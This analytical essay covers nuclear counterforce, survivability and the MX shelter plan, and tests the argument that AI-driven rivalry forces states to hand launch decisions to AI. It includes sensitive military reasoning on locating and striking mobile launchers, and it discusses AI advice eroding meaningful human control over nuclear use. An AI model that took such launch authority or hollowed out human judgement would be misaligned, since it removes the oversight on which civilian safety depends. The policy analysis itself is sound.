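# Cheap countermeasures or AI adoption: how nuclear states respond to counterforce threats

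## Counterforce, retaliation and the argument that rivalry forces delegation to AI

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to retaliate with damage that no gain from attacking would justify. The threat holds only as long as enough of a state's nuclear weapons would survive an enemy's first attack. Strategists therefore distinguish counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command, from attacks on its cities. A surprise counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate seriously is called a disarming first strike.

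For most of the nuclear age, a counterforce strike against a large arsenal seemed very unlikely to succeed. More accurate missiles, cheaper satellites and artificial intelligence have made that less certain. A state that fears for its forces can build more missiles, move them, bury them, hide them among decoys or send them to sea. It can also automate parts of its warning and launch decisions, and some writers on AI risk expect rivalry to push states to do so even if they would rather not. How a threatened state responds, and at what cost, therefore bears on the wider dispute about whether humans will keep control of AI.

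### Second strikes and how to defeat them

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. It depends less on how many warheads a state owns in peacetime than on survivability, the share of the force that planners expect to remain usable after an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why this capability matters politically. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that matter enough to Russia, because pressing hard risks nuclear escalation. If Russia had no second-strike capability, much of that limit would disappear.

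Lalwani named three ways to defeat a retaliatory force. An attacker could destroy the weapons, which means finding every silo, submarine and mobile launcher (a heavy vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile) and hitting them all almost at once. It could cut the command links, so that the weapons survive but nobody can order their use. Or it could intercept whatever the victim fires. A real attacker would probably combine these methods. A cyberattack on communications could give it time to hunt launchers, and it could then use interceptors against any missiles it had failed to destroy.

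How hard each route is depends on the country attacked. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), it is extremely difficult to imagine an attack that destroys a large part of the American weapons, which sit in hundreds of hardened silos, on bombers that can disperse in a crisis, and on submarines in the open ocean. Command is more vulnerable, because an attack that killed the president and the senior military leaders could leave an intact arsenal with nobody to give the order. The United States guards against this with aircraft from which leaders can keep commanding, and with procedures for launch on warning, which let the president order a strike after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads detonate.

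Interception is the least promising of the three at present. A defence has to track possibly hundreds of missiles, distinguish warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, all within the half hour or so that a land-based missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States. Winter-Levy estimated that a system now under discussion in Washington would cost around $3.5 trillion over twenty years, and that it might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's.

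### Hardening, concealment and numbers

Planners have kept arsenals survivable through hardening, concealment and redundancy. Hardening protects missiles, aircraft and commanders from near misses by putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers. Concealment uses movement or disguise to keep the attacker from knowing where to aim. Redundancy gives the attacker more targets, of more kinds, than it can deal with.

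In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *International Security* that computers had made hardening and concealment much less effective, while arms cuts after the Cold War had left arsenals smaller. Their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. The chance rose because submarine crews could determine their position more precisely and missile guidance had improved.

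If each shot were independent, an attacker in 1985 would have needed 25 warheads per silo to match the odds that one warhead offered in 2017. It also could not have used them in quick succession, because the first explosions would have destroyed or deflected the warheads behind them. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that accuracy removes this obstacle too. A modern warhead may fail in flight, but it will not miss, so no wasted explosion can block a second warhead. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and can burst high enough to cause little fallout. A first strike would therefore kill fewer civilians, which may make it more tempting in a crisis.

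The case that nuclear forces are becoming harder to conceal rests on radar satellites, drones, sensors left on the ground, the ability to detect more kinds of signal, and faster transmission to commanders. Satellites have also become cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT imaging satellites, first launched in 1986, with Planet's SkySats. A SPOT weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and had a ground resolution of 10 metres. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre, and the 21 SkySats pass over a given target about six times a day. Fetter and Sankaran think this trend also helps the defender, because large constellations in low orbit could replace the few high satellites that warning and communication now depend on, and would be harder to knock out.

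Few critics dispute the claim about hardening. They mostly dispute the claim about concealment, especially for ballistic missile submarines, the usually nuclear-powered vessels that carry long-range missiles and survive by staying hidden. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines are vulnerable. Better listening equipment and data processing helped the US Navy follow Soviet submarines during the Cold War, and Lieber and Press assume that further advances will again make submarines easier to track. Snyder and Pelopidas reply that physics limits detection, and that the number to estimate is the greatest range at which anyone could detect an American submarine. Lieber and Press do not estimate it. The submarines' exact noise levels are secret, but an estimate could start from a reasonable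 public figure from the 1980s, 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class.

Lieber and Press had already answered the submarine objection in March 2018, in their reply to a letter from Alvin Saperstein of Wayne State University. They argued that submarines are not inherently secure, because the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. They added that new American submarines will have to evade whatever sensors appear over the next 30 to 40 years, and that Russian and Chinese ones face a harder task because the United States leads in undersea warfare. This is a fair reason not to assume that submarines will always be safe, but the evidence concerns Soviet submarines and doesn't include a detection range. Ludvik had noticed the same gap, that the article establishes how vulnerable submarines were and could become, but not how vulnerable they are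 now. He has a similar reservation about mobile launchers. Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network sensors could cover, and conceded in a footnote that the result does not apply to countries as large as Russia or China.

Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT, writing alongside Saperstein, complained that Lieber and Press had catalogued only the trends that help seekers, without comparing them with what hiders could do in response. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures, which are steps a threatened state takes to make its forces harder to find, hit or exhaust, can work. They concluded that states with considerable resources would find it easier to keep their forces secure than poorer ones would, which implies that a state's vulnerability to counterforce depends largely on what it can spend on countermeasures.

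### Why a few survivors are enough

Destroying every target is difficult even when the attacker knows where they all are. Suppose there are 200 silos and each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. One warhead per silo would leave 20 silos intact on average. Two per silo would leave 2 on average if the warheads fail independently, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Three per silo, or 600 warheads in all, would raise that chance to about 82 percent. All of these figures would change if the warheads shared a guidance fault or if the missile crews were warned in time to launch.

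So an attacker can become more certain of destroying silos by using more warheads. This doesn't work against a weapon whose location is unknown, a problem called location uncertainty, unless the attacker has enough warheads to cover the whole area where the weapon might be. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation. Winter-Levy put the load of a single submarine at as many as 200 warheads, and if even one submarine escapes, that is probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

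Most academic theorists think a counterforce strike is worthless unless it succeeds completely. If a tenth of Russia's arsenal got through, it would devastate the United States, so destroying the other nine tenths would gain nothing worth the risk. American policy has long followed another view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is vastly different from losing twenty and that the ability to reduce the toll makes threats more credible. No technical fact can settle this disagreement, because it depends on what leaders would find unacceptable. But a state whose enemy believes in damage limitation has reason to worry well before its last missile becomes vulnerable.

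### What AI adds to the attack

Much of AI's value to an attacker lies in making better use of data it already has. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy gave the example of mobile launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an attacker could train an image-recognition system on the many pictures of them and also use public facts about their weight and speed. Such a system could shrink the area to search, and therefore to bombard, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

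A second gain comes from fusion, which combines data from different sensors into one picture. Cloud and darkness block a camera's view but not a radar's. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, a launcher crew facing both sensors has to defeat both at once, which is much harder than hiding from either alone, but the data links joining the sensors are also a weakness. At sea, the hope is to merge sonar, magnetic readings and faint wakes on radar images into a track that no single instrument could produce.

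AI might also make counterforce weapons cheaper. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, observes that surveillance constellations, space-based interceptors and better guidance all rely on known technology, but states don't build them on the necessary scale because they are expensive and slow to develop. If AI automated most of the engineering, unit costs could fall by orders of magnitude. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might reach command posts, or the nuclear weapons themselves, unusually fast.

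Rivals can see a state deploy large numbers of seabed sensors or interceptors, but they may see no sign that it has become better at analyzing images it already collects. A targeted state could therefore go on trusting a countermeasure that has stopped working.

By contrast, Edward Geist, a scholar at RAND, expects AI to improve deception at least as much as detection, and calls it a "fog of war machine". *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) presents Geist's view beside the more alarmed accounts. In June 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expected key parts of technologically advanced states' second-strike forces to survive in the near term. Smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may well become more vulnerable. The threat from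 AI-assisted counterforce is thus more credible against some states than others, and the most exposed states tend to have the least money to respond.

### From rivalry to delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent statement of the idea that competition makes people give up control to machines, though it has little to do with nuclear weapons. It argues that humans could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power, because those who resist the pressure to hand over control eventually lose their place to those who do not. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that lets AI decide faster. Likewise, a country that relies on humans for its defence may be at a disadvantage against one willing to give more power to AI.

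A state that fears a disarming first strike looks like an extreme case of this, with its survival at stake and minutes in which to act. Applied to that state, the argument has four steps:

1. AI makes counterforce a serious threat.
2. The threatened state cannot restore its second strike more cheaply by other means.
3. Handing military decisions to AI would restore it.
4. So the state has to delegate, that is, give a machine (or a procedure run by machines) decisions that a human commander used to make.

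The premise about cheaper means matters most, and the general argument has no obvious counterpart to it. Firms in a market have to match their rivals' performance, and Kulveit and colleagues likewise write of states that adopt AI to maintain their *relative* power. But a state that relies on retaliation can fall far behind in every kind of AI and still deter an attack, provided that enough of its missiles survive. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stressed on 80,000 Hours that the means of protecting them can be crude, such as netting over roads, vehicles that look and behave like launchers, and real launchers that drive faster. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's.

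The premise about delegation is also questionable, because delegation helps only against an attack on command or one that leaves too little time to decide. A machine that decides quickly can fire missiles before the attack lands or after the commanders are dead, but it cannot hide a submarine or strengthen a silo. There are also older ways to prepare for an attack on command. Britain has prepared for the loss of its whole leadership by placing a letter from the prime minister aboard its missile submarines. If the captain concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, the captain opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate.

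Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the state will do whatever a secure second strike requires. History gives some reason to doubt that it will. As Ludvik points out, it has always been uncertain whether small arsenals would survive an attack, and stronger enemies have considered disarming them. None of those crises ended in a disarming strike, which he attributes mainly to conventional deterrence, but also to alliances, norms and geography. A government might decide to accept the risk that its arsenal would not survive.

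Critics have attacked the general thesis on other grounds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind two such gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that accounts of this kind assume, openly or tacitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is the less controversial part of the nuclear version. If decoys and tunnels were cheap enough, the argument would fail even if AI kept improving at its present pace.

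### Three things that "AI adoption" can mean

Whether states are yielding to the pressure depends on which uses of AI one counts. The term "AI adoption" covers any military use of AI. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares AI to electricity, a technology that many other capabilities use and that is not itself a weapon. Assessing the four-step argument requires distinguishing three kinds of use.

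One kind of AI use is in analysis and industry. An army may use image recognition to check how its own decoys look from orbit, or AI design software to build missiles more cheaply. These uses are AI adoption, and they may strengthen the second strike considerably, but they don't move any launch decision from a human to a machine. If they counted as evidence that rivalry forces delegation to AI, that argument would be almost impossible to disprove, since every state with a modern military will have some of them.

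AI can also advise officers on warning and launch by interpreting sensor data, predicting what the enemy will do or recommending a response, while a human still decides. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI think undermining the conditions for meaningful human judgement is a greater danger than removing humans from the process. An officer who has only a few minutes, cannot see the basis for a recommendation and is used to trusting the system may approve whatever it recommends. This intermediate case fits the general thesis best, because Kulveit and colleagues expect leaders to keep their formal authority while the substance of their decisions comes from AI.

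The last is delegation of the launch decision itself, the only one that plainly satisfies the argument's conclusion. Governments that discuss the subject deny any such plan. By SIPRI's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that there are no agreed definitions of a "human in the loop" and no mechanism for enforcing the principle. A state could keep its promise and still rely on AI advice so heavily that the advice came close to being the decision. How far a government would go may depend on how secure it feels, a hypothesis that *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* develops.

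### The cost-exchange ratio

Whether a countermeasure is cheap depends partly on what it costs the other side. The cost-exchange ratio is what the attacker must spend to cancel one more unit of the defender's force, divided by what that unit cost the defender. If a defender builds a dummy launcher for $1 million, and the attacker cannot tell it from a real one, the attacker has to aim two more warheads at it. At $5 million each, the warheads cost $10 million, so the ratio is 10. When the ratio is above 1, each addition to the defender's force costs the attacker more than it costs the defender.

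The ratio can shift quickly. If an image-recognition system can identify the dummy using $10,000 worth of computing, the attacker no longer needs the extra warheads and the ratio drops to 0.01. If the dummy still works but warheads fall to $400,000 each, the ratio drops to 0.8. Pimpale expects AI to reverse the ratio by making the attacker's weapons cheap. In missile defence, the countermeasure is still clearly cheaper for now, since a decoy that flies beside a retaliating warhead often costs much less than the interceptor sent to meet it.

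A high ratio does not guarantee safety. At 10 to 1, an attacker with twenty times the money can still keep up, which is why the same dummy launcher might protect China and fail to protect North Korea. The ratio also doesn't show whether countermeasures are a better choice than delegation. Connecting a launch system to an algorithm might cost very little money, but it creates a risk that a software error will start a nuclear war, and a government has to weigh that risk against the cost of tunnels and trucks. Countermeasures carry risks too. Winter-Levy pointed out that launchers that drive faster crash more often, and that a state that stays off the radio to avoid interception has a harder time controlling its forces.

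## The American plan to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, 1979–1983

The largest plan for hiding nuclear weapons among empty targets was American. In September 1979 President Jimmy Carter announced that the Air Force would move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. An attacker who couldn't tell the full shelters from the empty ones would have to attack all of them. The government argued about the plan for two years and never built the shelters.

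### Why the silos seemed unsafe

The United States then kept 1,052 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed silos. Medalia (1981) told Congress in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* that many Americans thought a Soviet first strike could destroy perhaps 90 percent of them, either already or within a few years. Firing one warhead at each silo would have used only about a quarter of the Soviet Union's accurate warheads.

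Sceptics thought the danger was mainly theoretical. Neither country had flown its missiles over the North Pole, so unknown variations in gravity along that path might push warheads off course. The attacker would also have to coordinate thousands of warheads without a rehearsal. American intelligence agencies replied that twenty years of satellite and survey measurements had made the errors from gravity small. Others argued that the dispute hardly mattered, because deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed they could destroy.

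Congress had insisted in 1976 that the MX have a survivable base on land. Each missile was to carry ten warheads, which would have made it an unusually valuable target in an ordinary silo. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reviewed a wide range of basing options and found five that were feasible and offered reasonable prospects of survival. All five had serious risks, high costs or other large drawbacks, and none was likely to protect the missile much before 1990.

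### How the shelters would have worked

Planners had been looking for alternatives to silos since the mid-1960s. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a history from DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, divides most of their ideas into two groups. Some moved missiles freely over very large areas by truck, train, aircraft or submarine, and others gave each missile several fixed places to hide. The MX was too big to travel freely by road, because it would have weighed 1.6 million pounds with its launcher and transporter.

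Carter's plan gave each missile its own cluster of 23 horizontal shelters. About every six months, a transporter would move the missile to a different shelter in the cluster. Each empty shelter would hold a mass simulator, a 500,000-pound arch of steel and concrete that imitated the missile and its launcher. The transporter would stop at all 23 shelters on every trip. At each stop it would exchange either one simulator for another or a simulator and the missile, and these exchanges were supposed to look the same to an observer.

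The Air Force called the task of keeping the missiles' locations secret "preservation of location uncertainty". Medalia lists the signals that could give a sheltered missile away: sound, heat, radio traffic, chemical traces, magnetism, nuclear radiation and ground vibrations. Each decoy had to match the missile on all of these, both in the shelter and on the road, to fool satellites, ground sensors and spies. A single reliable difference would have let the Soviet Union attack 200 shelters and ignore the other 4,400. The Office of Technology Assessment considered the problem equivalent to developing a new technology.

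Arms control made hiding the missiles harder, because the Soviet Union had to be able to count them without finding them. Workers would assemble each missile in a designated area and move it slowly along a special road to its cluster. They would close the cluster's entrance with an earth mound that took at least a day to move. The shelters would also have removable ports, so that satellites could confirm that a cluster held no more than one missile. GAO, Congress's audit office, thought in 1981 that these ports were probably unnecessary.

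Nobody knew how long the secret would last. Guy Barasch of Los Alamos National Laboratory expected it to hold through the 1980s but was concerned about the situation 20 or 25 years later. The Air Force planned to have a team of experts, with better information than Soviet analysts could expect to get, look for the missiles and correct whatever gave them away. Supporters added that uncertainty would also restrain Soviet leaders, who would have to bet their country on having found every missile. This is a good argument about deterrence, but American planners couldn't have used it to determine whether the shelters still worked.

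### How many missiles would have survived

Suppose the attacker has W warheads, each with a probability p of destroying the shelter it is aimed at, and aims them at separate shelters chosen blindly. On average a fraction W/4,600 of the missiles come under attack, and a fraction p of those are lost. The expected number of survivors is therefore

200 × (1 − pW/4,600),

provided that W is no larger than 4,600. With 2,300 warheads and p = 0.85, half the missiles come under attack, 85 are lost and 115 survive. Those 115 would carry 1,150 warheads. Luck would not change the result much. If the hiding places and the warhead failures are independent, the standard deviation is about seven missiles.

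The Air Force assumed the Soviets would keep to the limits in SALT II, the arms treaty Carter had signed in June 1979, and planned against roughly 2,700 accurate Soviet warheads. About 100 of the 200 missiles would survive an attack of that size. The table keeps p at 0.85 and varies the number of warheads and what the attacker knows.

| Attacker's position | Shelters it must attack | Warheads | Expected surviving missiles |
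|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worked example | 4,600 | 2,300 | 115 |
| Air Force planning figure | 4,600 | 2,700 | 100 |
| One warhead for every shelter | 4,600 | 4,600 | 30 |
| Larger force, with second shots at some shelters | 4,600 | 7,000 | 17 |
| Half the shelters correctly ruled out | 2,300 | 2,300 | 30 |
| Every missile located | 200 | 400 | 4 or 5 |

The protection offered by the 4,400 extra shelters depended entirely on keeping the missiles' locations secret. An attacker that can rule out half the shelters gains exactly as much as it would by doubling its warheads from 2,300 to 4,600. If it can locate every missile, 400 warheads do more damage than 7,000 fired blindly.

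A smaller system would also have saved far fewer missiles per dollar. In 1981 the Reagan administration considered putting 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters for $28.7 billion, compared with $40.7 billion for the full system. But 2,700 warheads are enough to hit each of 1,000 shelters twice, and the chance of surviving two shots is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percent. About two missiles would survive, at more than $14 billion each. The full system would have cost about 40 percent more and saved about 45 times as many missiles. The Congressional Budget Office had warned in 1979 that the plan was "indivisible", meaning that Congress could not cut the number of shelters to save money without endangering the purpose of the system.

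### What each side would have had to spend

Early in 1980 the Air Force expected the system to cost about $33 billion. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* reported that inflation would raise this to at least $56 billion, and noted doubts about whether the project could get enough land, water, electricity and building materials. By September 1981 the estimate for acquisition alone had reached $40.7 billion in 1982 dollars, with spending expected to exceed $10 billion in both 1985 and 1986.

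A bigger worry was that the Soviet Union might build more warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that without treaty limits, the Soviet Union could aim 7,000 warheads at the shelters by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. For 100 missiles to survive, the United States would need 360 missiles in 8,250 shelters by 1990, and 550 missiles in 12,500 shelters by 1995. With these numbers, the formula above gives almost exactly 100 surviving missiles in both cases.

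These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost-exchange ratio, which is the Soviet cost of adding a warhead divided by the American cost of offsetting it. Going from 4,600 to 8,250 shelters would have offset 4,300 additional Soviet warheads. The full system was priced at $12 billion more than the small one, for an additional 3,600 shelters and 100 missiles. At that rate, the expansion would have cost at least $12 billion, or a little under $3 million for each warhead it offset. The ratio would have been above 1 only if another Soviet warhead, with its share of a missile and silo, cost more than that.

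An extra warhead probably would have cost more if the Soviet Union had to build a new missile to carry it. But it could have divided the payload of its existing missiles among more, smaller warheads. It had tested its largest missile, the SS-18, with ten, and Medalia reports the fear that it might go to twenty. These extra warheads would have been cheap. SALT II would have forbidden them, but the Senate never ratified it, so the plan's economics depended on a treaty that was not in force.

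Timing also worked against the United States. Soviet planners could count the shelters and knew how many warheads they had, while American planners had to estimate the Soviet force years ahead. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if the United States built 4,600 shelters and only then discovered that it needed more, it would have to wait until the mid-1990s for a survivable force.

Supporters had a cheaper answer to extra warheads, a short-range interceptor hidden in one of the 23 shelters. It would fire only at the warhead heading for the missile. If it worked, an attacker would need 46 warheads per cluster instead of 23. However, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited such a defence, and the interceptor would also have to be disguised. Its short range meant it had to be near the missile, so finding one would have narrowed the search for the other.

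### Cancellation

The shelters would have spread across a rectangle of about 42,000 square miles, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), where engineers tested parts of the system. Carter stressed that the public would lose access to only 33 square miles of it. But Deseret News' *How the MX missile fits into the U.S. defense strategy* (1980) reported that the project would also need 12,000 miles of new road and two large air bases. Utah's governor, Scott Matheson, called the project "the most important public policy decision in Utah's history".

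Local politicians at first welcomed the jobs, according to an EBSCO reference article, but opposition then grew among ranchers, Native Americans and environmentalists. In May 1981 the Mormon Church, to which more than 70 percent of Utah's people belonged, asked the government to find another solution. Its leaders were concerned about scarce water, a fragile desert and the arrival of tens of thousands of temporary workers and their families. They pointed out that the shelters would make the region a target, and that an attack would nearly annihilate what their community had built. Supporters answered that a Soviet first strike would hit many other military sites anyway, so attacking the shelters would add relatively few deaths.

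Ronald Reagan had criticised the shelters during his 1980 campaign. In March 1981 his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, appointed a panel under the physicist Charles Townes to review the alternatives. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, which defended land basing, considered the appointment an ominous sign for the missile. In June, two Republican senators from the affected states, Jake Garn of Utah and Paul Laxalt of Nevada, published a critique of the plan. Laxalt, a close friend of Reagan's, had chaired his campaign. The Air Force and the Armed Services Committees of both houses still strongly supported the full plan.

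Reagan cancelled the shelter plan on October 2, 1981. His stated reason was that however many shelters the United States built, the Soviet Union could build more missiles faster and just as cheaply. Without a cap on warheads, at least the claim about speed was plausible. But he proposed putting the first MX missiles in strengthened existing silos while the Pentagon studied a permanent basing plan. Those missiles would have been far easier to destroy than the ones in Carter's shelters, so land and local opposition explain the choice better than the survival figures do.

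### Harder silos, Dense Pack and deep tunnels

A November 1981 Congressional Research Service brief listed a dozen options, from small submarines to giving up new land-based missiles. Several relied on burying the missiles.

The simplest option was to build a stronger silo. Close to a nuclear explosion, peak pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so a silo that withstands ten times the pressure can survive a blast about 2.15 times closer. A warhead with an 85 percent chance of destroying an existing silo would have about a 34 percent chance against one ten times harder. If the attacker then halved its typical miss distance, the chance would rise to about 80 percent. Hardening therefore gave only temporary protection against a rival whose accuracy was improving, and it could not save a silo inside the crater. A surviving missile would launch as usual if the silo door still opened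 and the debris was not too deep.

In November 1982 Reagan proposed a different use of hard silos, which became known as Dense Pack. It would have placed 100 MX missiles about 1,800 feet apart in a strip about 14 miles long near Cheyenne, Wyoming. The silos were to be hard enough that one explosion could not destroy two of them. Placing them close together was supposed to cause what planners called fratricide, in which early explosions stop the warheads behind them. Enough missiles would survive the attack to then launch through the debris.

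Engineers had some evidence that a missile could get out of a shelter covered with soil. In tests for an earlier vertical shelter in Nevada, a mechanism pushed a 348,000-pound dummy missile and canister through a 50,000-pound layer of soil until it stood 40 feet above the ground.

The claim about fratricide was weaker. Medalia had already described two ways to avoid fratricide when attacking ordinary silo fields. The attacker could explode all its warheads at almost the same moment, or start at one side of the field and sweep across it on a precise schedule. Both are difficult, but a state planning a disarming first strike would have years to work on them. It could also keep exploding warheads above the field at intervals to stop the surviving missiles from leaving. Three of the five Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed Dense Pack, and in December 1982 the House of Representatives voted to remove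 the money for producing the missile.

Deep basing, the most extreme form of burial, was a proposal to place missiles and crews in tunnels up to about 3,000 feet underground, where rock would protect them even from very large weapons exploding overhead. Supporters thought it would complement the shelters, because an attacker would need many small warheads to destroy the shelters and a few very large ones to destroy the tunnels.

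The difficulty was getting the missiles out after an attack, which would probably wreck any existing exits. The crews would have to bore a new exit through rock and rubble and bring the missile up through it. That might take days, during which they would need power, air and a way to receive orders through the rock. Such a force could threaten delayed retaliation, but it couldn't deliver the rapid strikes on Soviet silos that the Air Force wanted the MX for.

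### Fifty missiles in old silos

After Dense Pack failed, Reagan turned to a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and developing a small missile with a single warhead, which would make each launcher a less valuable target. Congress later limited the MX to 50, and the Air Force installed them in Wyoming between 1986 and 1988. It never deployed the small missile. The United States fielded no mobile ICBM between 1956 and 1983, the period covered by *Echoes That Never Were* (2006), a dissertation on the subject, and it has not fielded one since.

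If each Soviet warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying a silo, 100 warheads would have left about one of the 50 missiles. The commission accepted that weakness because the Soviet Union could not easily destroy the silos, the bombers and the submarines in port at once. An attack timed to catch one part of the force would give another part warning, and the submarines at sea would survive anyway.

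This outcome weakens the argument that a threatened state must do whatever restores its second strike. Largely for political reasons, the United States gave up a countermeasure that would have worked against a limited number of warheads for as long as it could keep secret which shelters held missiles. It left its new missiles vulnerable and relied on other forces rather than handing the launch decision to a machine, and the president could still choose to launch on warning.

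A poorer state without submarines might not have that choice, but it might find shelters much easier to build. Critics of Carter's plan complained that the Soviet Union would win any competition in shelters because it had emptier land and fewer restraints on construction. China has since dug large silo fields that it may have only partly filled.

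## Mobile launchers against radar satellites

The MX was too heavy to travel freely by road, but Russia, China and North Korea keep lighter missiles on mobile launchers. Like Carter's proposed shelters, these launchers protect missiles by keeping an attacker uncertain of their location, but they don't require building 4,600 shelters. Bracken (2020) observes in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that since the 1990s nearly every nuclear state except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles. Winter-Levy said on 80,000 Hours that mobile missiles were politically unviable in America because people would have been frightened to see nuclear weapons driven around cities.

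To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, send its position to a weapon, and strike before it moves too far. The attacker also has to do this for the whole force at about the same time, since a few surviving missiles may be enough to retaliate.

### Watching from orbit

Satellite cameras alone cannot track mobile launchers, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Over land, the two occur together about 30 percent of the time on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite camera could have seen all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

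Radar has neither limit, and a satellite can use it in two main ways. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects as it moves, simulating a much larger antenna to produce an image of the ground. It can scan a wide strip coarsely or hold its beam on one spot for a sharp picture. Moving-target radar detects the small shift in frequency that a moving vehicle adds to its echo. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed shifts every echo by far more than a truck's does. Canada's RADARSAT-2 still detected cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h.

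Moving-target radar loses a launcher when it stops, and a high-resolution radar image covers too little ground to search a province. The attacker therefore has to follow a moving vehicle in one mode, find it in another when it parks, and confirm that the vehicle that later drives off is the same one. If two trucks enter a tunnel and one comes out, the radar data may not show which.

### How far a launcher can get

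Every minute between the last detection and the explosion adds to the area that the attacker must hit. If the launcher drives at speed v for a time t and can go in any direction, that area is

A = π(vt)².

A mobile launcher travelling at 50 km/h can get up to 17 km away in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 870 square kilometres. Doubling either the speed or the time quadruples the area.

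Launchers can't travel in every direction. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, note that the Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads and might be unable to leave them in rough country. If a launcher moves at speed v on a single road with no junctions, then after a delay t the attacker has to cover a length of 2vt, which only doubles when the delay doubles. Each junction adds another stretch of road, and in a dense network the problem becomes two-dimensional again.

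The table assumes a launcher moving at 50 km/h and a warhead that destroys any launcher within 3 km. Each warhead covers 6 km of road, or about 23 square kilometres of open country, where the circles of destruction have to overlap to leave no gaps.

| Minutes since last detection | Farthest distance | Area if it can drive anywhere | Warheads needed | Length of a single road | Warheads needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
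| 10 | 8 km | 220 km² | about 9 | 17 km | 3 |
| 20 | 17 km | 870 km² | about 37 | 33 km | 6 |
| 40 | 33 km | 3,490 km² | about 150 | 67 km | 12 |

Twenty minutes is an optimistic delay for an attacker that relies on land-based missiles. An Air Force analysis in 1988 found that better procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. A half-hour flight brings the total to about 42 minutes, even if the attacker identifies the launcher and decides to fire instantly. By then, the launcher could be 35 km away. Submarines firing from closer in would shorten the delay, as would an armed drone that already has the launcher in view.

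### MacDonald's study of radar satellites

In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald worked out when radar satellites could track mobile launchers, what that would cost, and how the launchers' owners could prevent it.

The study links several models. MacDonald designed satellite constellations and simulated their orbits many times with random variations, to estimate how often they would detect launchers on the ground. He used a second model to calculate how uncertain the attacker would remain about each launcher's position. He then tiled that area of uncertainty with warhead footprints, much as in the table above, to find how large an attack would have to be. Finally, he applied the models to attacks on a peer and on a weaker opponent, based on real nuclear forces, to find how many satellites the attacker would need.

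The answer was 50 or more, depending on the conditions, for a total of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that several cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat such a system. He concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much less survivable.

A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* describes the attacker's knowledge of a launcher's position as a probability distribution, which changes after failed searches as well as successful ones. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to have taken any of three roads from a junction. The radar searches one road, with a 90 percent chance of detecting the launcher if it is there, and finds nothing. The chance that the launcher took that road falls from 33 percent to about 5 percent, and the chance for each of the others rises to about 48 percent.

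The defender can disrupt this tracking by moving launchers only during gaps in satellite coverage. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher crew can predict the next gap, drive during it and hide before it closes. After three gaps of 20 minutes, the launcher could be up to 50 km from where the attacker last saw it, in an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. The Stanton Foundation proposal, whose findings were explicitly tentative, argues that Lieber and Press overlooked this when they suggested that a fairly small constellation might be enough. Before attacking a whole force, the attacker would need to track it continuously for days or weeks, and the defender would have many gaps to use in that time.

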